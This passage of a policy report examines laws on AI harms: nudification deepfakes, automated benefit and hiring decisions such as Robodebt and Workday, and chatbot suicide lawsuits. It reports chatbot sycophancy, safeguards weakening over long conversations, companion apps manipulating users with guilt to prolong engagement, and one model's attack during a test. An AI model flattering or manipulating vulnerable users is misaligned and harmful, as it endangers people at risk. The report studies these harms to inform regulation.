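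The Act covers an image whether it came from Grok, a nudify site or somebody's laptop, so it applies however widely the technology has spread. But it only partly addresses the harm. The victim has to find the image first, and other people can save and repost it during the 48 hours that platforms have to remove it. The Act does not prohibit making an image and keeping it, or running a nudify site. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes many of the bikini pictures that Grok made.

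Sharing a sexual deepfake has been a crime in England and Wales since 2024. In 2025, Parliament also made it a crime to create one of an adult or ask someone else to, and the government brought that offence into force in February 2026, after the Grok scandal. It applies even to a person who uses a downloaded model and never shows anyone the result.

For child abuse material, the law also covers the models themselves. Britain bans adapting a model to make such images and distributing a model adapted in this way, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). This law restricts training according to its purpose, so it applies equally to a huge model and to a small file made on a gaming graphics card.

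Platforms in Britain also have duties. In September 2026 Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. A common measure is to compute a digital fingerprint of each known image and block anything that matches it. This works well against reposted copies but not against new images, which a nudify site can produce in moments.

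### The EU's ban on nudification tools

Until 2026 the EU treated nudification mainly as a matter of illegal content, privacy and transparency, according to Euronews (2026). The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban on nudification tools. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament both added one in March, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The ban became law in July, in the same regulation that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, and has applied since 2 December.

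The adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), prohibits AI systems that generate realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child abuse material. A company breaks the law by putting a system on the market in either of two cases:

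- the system is intended to produce such material;
- the system foreseeably and reproducibly produces it, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The regulation states that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. The EU therefore chose to regulate what companies sell and what people do with it, rather than how models are trained.

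Nudify sites fall under the first case unless they can show consent. Under the regulation, a system intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, and the checkboxes that most sites use can hardly meet that standard. Grok would fall under the second case. The EU's AI Office would handle the matter instead of a national regulator, because Grok is built into a very large platform.

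If the ban had applied a year earlier, it would have covered the worst of Grok's images but not all of them. The ban excludes pictures in which clothing covers the intimate parts, so generating a picture of a stranger in a bikini may still be legal under the AI Act, though other laws may apply.

Open-weight models are harder to fit into these rules. When people get around a system's safeguards, its provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. The regulation mentions open-source releases as an example. A company can do very little about existing copies of weights it has already published. It is unclear how much the ban requires of a developer like Alibaba, whose model other people build into nudify sites. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

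### Anonymous operators and the companies they depend on

Mantzarlis checked the ten most-visited nudify sites on the morning the ban took effect, and nine were still accessible in Germany and Italy. A test of ten sites used a photorealistic picture of a person who did not exist, to avoid undressing anyone real. None rejected the picture for its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

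The first day is too early to judge a ban, and the test could not prove that any site broke the law, because the law protects only real people. Mantzarlis suggests regulators need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a legal exemption that lets testers use donated photographs of real people.

Finding the operators is harder. San Francisco's city attorney sued the people behind 16 popular nudify sites in 2024 but could not name some of them. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but these are little threat to someone regulators can't identify. A site that loses its web address can also return under a new one.

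The companies that nudify sites depend on are much easier to find. The sites rely on services from Google and from Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites. Mantzarlis also found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites. On 2 December the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Payment firms could also do a lot, since the sites presumably offer free images to attract paying customers. Operators might switch to cryptocurrency, but they would probably lose many casual users.

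Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition when it had not enforced its existing rules. This objection is strong for X, which already had to assess and reduce such risks under the Digital Services Act. It is weaker for nudify sites, because the Act's risk duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the biggest nudify sites had 6.3 million EU visits in October.

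Pressure on app stores, hosts and payment firms does not stop people from making deepfakes with a model on their own computer. The British offence of creating a deepfake still applies, but the police are unlikely to hear of the image unless its creator shares it or someone else finds it.

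## Automated decisions about benefits, jobs and insurance

Unlike the maker of a sexual deepfake, who may be impossible to find, a benefits agency or large employer is easy to find and usually believes it is following the law. When such an institution relies on software to decide who gets money or work, one error can affect many thousands of people, even if the software is very simple.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

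The Dutch state pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk-classification model to choose which applications to check. The model, a narrow system trained on past applications, gave each new one a score. Officials investigated the applications with the highest scores but could not see why a score was high. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, so foreigners were more likely to be investigated.

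The way the authority then reclaimed money did most of the damage. If parents had missed a signature or failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs themselves, it could demand the whole year's allowance back. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority refused normal payment plans to parents it judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019.

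Officials selected some of the victims without using the model. In 2014, for example, they stopped the allowances of about 300 families because the families used the same childminding agency.

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection of families fairer, but the selected families would still have faced the same demands.

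### Robodebt

In July 2015 the Australian government began looking for benefit overpayments by comparing the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the employer's figure usually covered a much longer period. According to the royal commission's account, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, if the recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then recorded a debt for any fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit paid.

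Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and rightly claims benefits in the other 13, when they earn nothing. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. For simplicity, say the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings | Benefit actually due | Benefit due according to the average |
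|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | None claimed |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$600 | A$175 |

The system concludes that the person received A$425 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and demands A$5,525 that they do not owe.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight but fails for people with irregular work. An expert who reported to the royal commission points out in Austaxpolicy that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

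The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. Tribunals then rejected the method in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. These decisions were not published and the government did not appeal against them, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case.

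In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. It settled a class action the next year and cancelled the debts, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission's 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted this finding in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, published the same day.

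A court approved a further settlement in June 2026, which took the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is considerably more than the government had tried to collect. The latest compensation is for about 125,000 people. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported plans for a law to exempt it from tax and income tests.

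Robodebt involved no machine learning, so there was no training run for a pause or a compute threshold to restrict. Working out one person's debt takes perhaps a hundred operations, so the calculations for all 400,000 people came to around 4 × 10^7, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025, *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias*). Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

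Workday sells the software, but its customers do the hiring. The court held that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Workday could still be liable as the employers' agent, because they had plausibly given it their usual task of rejecting and advancing applicants. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Mobley had to meet only a low bar for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

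In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin held that California's discrimination law can apply even when the applicants and the jobs are in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its Californian headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only job qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

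More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the group. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, since each employer decides whether to switch them on (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It also says the plaintiffs described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

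That comparison is weaker than it looks, because people join such a case after employers have rejected them. Their experiences cannot show whether the software made rejection more likely. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from Workday does not include it. The judge will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the tools discriminated, and the applicants have received no remedy.

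A limit on frontier training would not help them if the allegations are true, because software that compares a résumé with a job advertisement, like Amazon's hiring tool, does not need a frontier model.

### Why simple software did so much harm

Before Robodebt, officials checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year. At its busiest, the automated scheme issued about 20,000 notices a week. An official who misunderstands the law will also repeat the mistake, but colleagues may notice it before it affects 400,000 people.

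The government that sent the notices had the power to collect the money. Many recipients assumed it was right, or could not wait while they argued. They also had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Officials had previously done much of this checking with employers. Dutch parents similarly had to produce complete records to keep an allowance they had already spent on childcare. A rejected job applicant has even less information, and may never learn that software ranked the application.

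Appeals correct few errors when few people appeal. In a 2023 lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, families of elderly patients alleged that it relied on an algorithm to cut short the patients' nursing care. They claimed that patients won more than 90% of appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides what it covers. People presumably appeal when their case is strong, so the error rate for all refusals would be lower than 90%. Even if the error rate were much lower, almost every wrongful refusal would stand.

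None of this requires a capable model, so training restrictions do not address any of the three cases. Robodebt involved no frontier model, yet its false debts, converted to US dollars, exceeded the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53.

### Whether better models would help

Robodebt needed better data, and a better model would not have helped it much. Australian employers now report wages every payday, so an agency can compare most people's earnings with their benefits without averaging.

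Better models could help more with hiring, where software has to interpret what people write, but the research does not show bias steadily disappearing. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) gave three open-weight models résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests, and women's names in only 11.1%.

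In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five chatbots score about 361,000 invented résumés. The chatbots gave women higher scores than similar men, and black men lower scores than similar white men. The differences would have changed a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that newer models could appear unbiased in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of black and female candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably fix this. Altering how the models represented race and gender internally usually reduced the gap to below 1%,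 but an employer who rents a model over the internet cannot make that change.

These experiments used different methods, so they do not establish a trend. All of them also predate the models of late 2026. But they suggest that an employer can't assume a newer model is fair, or that its bias will be in the expected direction.

When many employers use the same model, they can also wrongly reject the same applicants, and no single employer can see this happening. Suppose each of ten employers has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If they all use the same model with the same settings, it could be as high as 30%. A more accurate model would lower the error rate, but if its accuracy persuaded more employers to adopt it, more of them would wrongly reject the same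 people.

### High-risk uses under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile, and reading employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. It classes others as high-risk, including filtering job applications, deciding whether to grant or reclaim public benefits, scoring people's credit, and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance.

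The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider must check that the system meets these requirements before selling it. The organisation using the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained staff to supervise it, monitor how it works and keep its logs. Public bodies, lenders and life and health insurers must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it.

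These duties, which EU legislators have postponed, would fit two of the three cases fairly well. Workday's tools filter applications, so both the company and its customers would have obligations. The Dutch tax authority would have had to examine its data for bias and give its officials a way to understand the scores. It could not have used the Act's exemption for some preparatory systems by arguing that the model only chose whom to check, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people, as this one did. The Act would still not have changed the Dutch rule that made parents repay everything.

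The high-risk duties would probably not cover Robodebt, whose averaging was a rule written by people. The Act defines AI partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and its explanatory text excludes systems that only carry out such rules.

### Colorado's act in its current form

Colorado passed the first broad American law on the use of AI in important decisions in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement dropped requirements including mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care (Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*). Worries about overregulation prompted the change, which came as the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws (Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026)). The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless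 a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that materially influences a decision about education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public services. The bill does not depend on a definition of AI. A company must tell people that it uses such technology. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to explain the technology's role and how to ask for a review.

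| | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Colorado's act |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules written by people | Probably excluded | Can be included |
| Check for bias before use | Provider must examine the data | Not required |
| Rights after an adverse decision | Explanation on request | Explanation, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Regulators, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

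Colorado's definition is broad enough to cover Robodebt's averaging, though the act excludes calculators and spreadsheets that need human analysis. It is less clear that the act would bind a benefits agency. It lists public benefits, but its duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", a phrase that fits a government department poorly. The act also excludes fraud prevention technologies. A court might limit that exclusion to checks that other laws require, but an agency with a model like the Dutch one would try to rely on it.

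Insurers count as complying with the new act if they are subject to an existing Colorado law against unfair discrimination through the use of algorithms and outside consumer data. That is reasonable if the insurance regulator enforces the older law well. The new act still covers insurers' decisions about their own employees.

The right to human review is the act's best answer to Robodebt. The reviewer must consider the original evidence, have the power to change the decision and not simply accept the system's output. A payslip showing no earnings in the disputed fortnights would have settled many Robodebt cases. In hiring, reviewers may find it hard not to simply accept the output. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates using simulated AI recommendations. When the AI was severely biased, participants followed it up to 90% of the time.

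The state has budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of one employee's time to enforce the act in its first year. People affected by a violation cannot sue under the act, but they keep their rights under other laws.

### Discrimination law and administrative law

The Workday case relies entirely on laws that apply to hiring with or without AI. American law forbids deliberate discrimination and, in many cases, a neutral practice that excludes one group far more often without a good business reason. The second rule suits software well, because applicants do not have to prove what its designers intended. But HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January, in line with two appeals court rulings, that the federal age law does not give job applicants this protection. The age claim was still in the case in November. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases under the second rule low priority,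 so enforcement depends more on private lawsuits.

Connecticut has barred employers since October from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Colorado's act contains a similar provision.

In Europe, data protection law already restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An organisation therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee approve the result as a formality.

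Administrative law eventually stopped Robodebt. A government needs a legal basis for a debt, and an average income is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. This rule fully addressed the cause and needed no definition of AI, yet the scheme ran for more than four years. A published, independent legal check before launch might have prevented nearly all of the harm.

### Where use-based rules fall short

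A use-based rule has to define which tools it covers, and suppliers and employers have an interest in staying outside the definition. Colorado's regulators asked the public to choose between two tests for when a tool influences a decision enough to count. The choice will determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. Compute thresholds have a similar problem, but a developer can calculate how many operations it uses to train a model, while it is much harder to measure how far a ranking influenced a recruiter.

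New York City's hiring law shows what can happen. Since July 2023 employers there have needed an independent bias audit each year for any tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio. The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit would not have tested Mobley's claim about age.

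Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because an employer may decide that its tool does not substantially assist decisions, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, as Mills notes, but only if someone finds the violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

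This is good evidence against relying on complaints from people who do not know that a tool assessed them. It is weaker evidence about audits themselves, because so few employers published any. A regulator that could demand records from employers, including those that claim their tools are exempt, would learn much more.

Defenders of these laws sometimes underrate the objection about compliance costs. If notices, records and reviews cost a company $20,000 a year, a firm with 100,000 applicants pays 20 cents per applicant, but a firm with 200 pays $100. The small firm may give up a useful tool, or buy one from a large supplier that handles the paperwork. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado published no estimate of the costs, and asks for at least a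 year between the final rules and the date the duties take effect. The Chamber represents the businesses that would pay, but an estimate would be useful to everyone. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules in the same consultation.

California's own rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January, apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers (Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*), so many smaller organisations are exempt. This spares small firms the cost but leaves their applicants unprotected. A better compromise might put most of the testing on the supplier, which can spread the cost over all its customers, and leave employers with simple duties such as notifying applicants and reviewing disputed decisions.

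Even a well-enforced law on hiring or benefits cannot prevent harm that occurs before anyone deploys a model, such as Mythos 5's attack on a software project during a test, or the theft of a model's weights. Preventing those harms requires duties on the people who build, test and store models.

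## Chatbots and self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, first used ChatGPT for homework and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A frontier law looks more relevant here than in the Robodebt case, because ChatGPT runs on some of the most capable models of their time.

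### Allegations and rulings

The Raines allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, discouraged him from confiding in his family and kept asking follow-up questions, according to *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers. The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement first (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

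Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still do harm in its other messages. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The admission was about ChatGPT in general, and no court has decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

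The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), and in August the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Lawyers filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose family's case was still undecided as of 1 December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

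The most important ruling so far came in a case against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge also treated the app as a product for claims about defects such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas the app expressed. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, as Moen (2026) points out in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, an app maker's review of court records. The parties settled, and Garcia dropped her claims in October 2026, three days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. As of 25 October, Moen had found no ruling that held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

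State governments have instead sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims about safety. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for children, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). These include a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, introduced in August. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

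### How often users raise suicide, and how chatbots respond

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy (2025).

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number, out of 800 million | Safety score, earlier GPT-5 | Safety score, updated GPT-5 |
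|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

These numbers do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About one American adult in 20 reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service this large will have many such users. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can alter the estimates considerably. The scores come from deliberately difficult test conversations, so they don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI was also grading its own product, and its clinical experts agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

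Independent tests have found weaknesses too. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians rate the risk in 30 questions about suicide. They then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest risk group. In the second-highest group, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. The researchers asked each question on its own, so they could not detect failures that appear only after hundreds of messages.

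The effects on users are harder to establish. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. There is also some evidence of benefit. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts, though the survey had no comparison group. None of this research can show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall.

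### Suspected causes and training compute

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. People often rate agreement highly, so this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is dangerous for someone who believes their family would be better off without them. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025).

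Sycophancy has some connection with model size. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei et al., 2023) found that it rose by about 20% when Google's PaLM models grew from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10% at 540 billion. But a small amount of further training on invented examples reduced it substantially. OpenAI's experience also suggests that the later stages of training matter more than size. Its 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company had not trained a larger model, and its routine tests before the release had looked good.

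Safeguards weaken in long conversations, plausibly because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After hundreds of despairing or intimate messages, the conversation may look very different from the short examples from which the model learned to respond safely, and any bad replies become a pattern for the model to continue. OpenAI estimates that its updated GPT-5 stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. It achieved its improvements by training the model further after pretraining and by changing the product. More recently, OpenAI added short safety summaries that help ChatGPT notice warning signs spread across many messages.

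Memory requires no extra training. A company stores notes about a user and adds them to later conversations, which can make a chatbot seem like a friend who knows the user well. After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI acknowledged that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory generally did so. Memory could also help if it carried a warning sign from one conversation into the next.

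Companies may also design chatbots to keep people talking. OpenAI says that holding users' attention is not its goal, while the states suing it allege that it uses flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. The evidence is stronger for companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that more than a third received a manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt. In the paper's experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. One of the six apps showed no sign of these tactics, so companies evidently choose whether to use them.

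More computing power can make a chatbot safer. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason at length before answering, because those models apply its safety rules more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)).

### Whether frontier duties could cover the harm

A pause would not prevent most of this harm because it would leave existing chatbots in service. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, six months before the first open letter asking for a pause. A halt in the spring of 2025 might have delayed GPT-5 and left more people talking to GPT-4o, though OpenAI could have used the time to retrain the older model. Dealing with a dangerous model would have meant withdrawing it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which no limit on training would have required.

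The American frontier laws miss this harm for different reasons. Outside estimates put GPT-4o's training compute between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which would exclude it from all three state laws. Even for a larger model, one death falls far short of what the laws define as a catastrophe. California's SB 53 requires companies to report some incidents with a single victim, but only if the death or injury results from stolen weights or a loss of control over the model. A chatbot that encourages a suicide while running normally on its owner's computers meets neither condition.

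Legislators could widen these duties. OpenAI has already added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for its new models, and it publishes the scores. A law could require every large developer to run such tests, on long conversations as well as single questions, and to report deaths. This seems a sensible reform because it would cover the most widely used chatbots through companies that regulators already supervise. It would still miss companion apps on smaller models unless legislators dropped the compute threshold.

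European Union rules partly address these harms. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk under the Act, which probably include GPT-4o. Developers must report even a single death within ten days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to even one person's physical or mental health within 15 days.

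The code's testing duties fit individual harm less well. Developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines manipulation in terms of large populations or important decision-makers, so it does not clearly cover a chatbot that deepens one teenager's despair. Public mental health appears only among further examples for developers to consider. A company could reasonably conclude that a fault affecting a million users a week is a risk to public mental health, but the code leaves much of that judgement to the company. The code therefore partly covers the harm, mainly by requiring developers to report it afterwards.

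The AI Act also has a rule on use that applies regardless of model size. It bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability in a way that distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban could apply to a companion app, but a regulator would have to show that the system exploited the vulnerability rather than merely responded badly to it.

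### Companion chatbot laws and measures for minors

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT probably qualifies, and so do small companion apps. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention starting in July 2027. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

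SB 243 covers the right products and acts before the harm, but its most specific duty is to refer users to crisis services. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, ChatGPT made more than 100 such referrals. An effective protocol would also have to stop the harmful replies between referrals, and SB 243 leaves the protocol's design to the company. New York has had a similar law since November 2025, with reminders for users of all ages. A Washington law that takes effect in January 2027 comes closer to addressing one of the causes, because it restricts manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot.

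The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to check users' ages. An effective ban would have kept Garcia's son off Character.AI. The ban would not protect adults, who were the users in six of the seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025. Every adult would also have to prove their age, which might deter people who turn to a chatbot for privacy.

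In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Such an inquiry gathers information that outsiders cannot get, but it does not require companies to change their products. The commission would have to bring a separate case under its powers against unfair and deceptive practices to require changes.

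### Product liability

Product liability applies to a chatbot of any size and to users of any age. Under strict liability, a family must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The family can therefore base its claim directly on the suspected causes, such as a reward for flattery or the lack of a cut-off in a dangerous conversation. Product liability can also help people outside California, such as the Habib family, whereas California's chatbot law covers operators that serve users in the state.

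Causation will be the hardest thing for families to prove. Suicide usually has several causes, and companies will argue, as OpenAI does about Adam Raine, that the person was already at risk before using the chatbot. Companies also invoke the First Amendment, as OpenAI has in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The settlement in Garcia's case left the free speech question open, so later families will have to argue it again.

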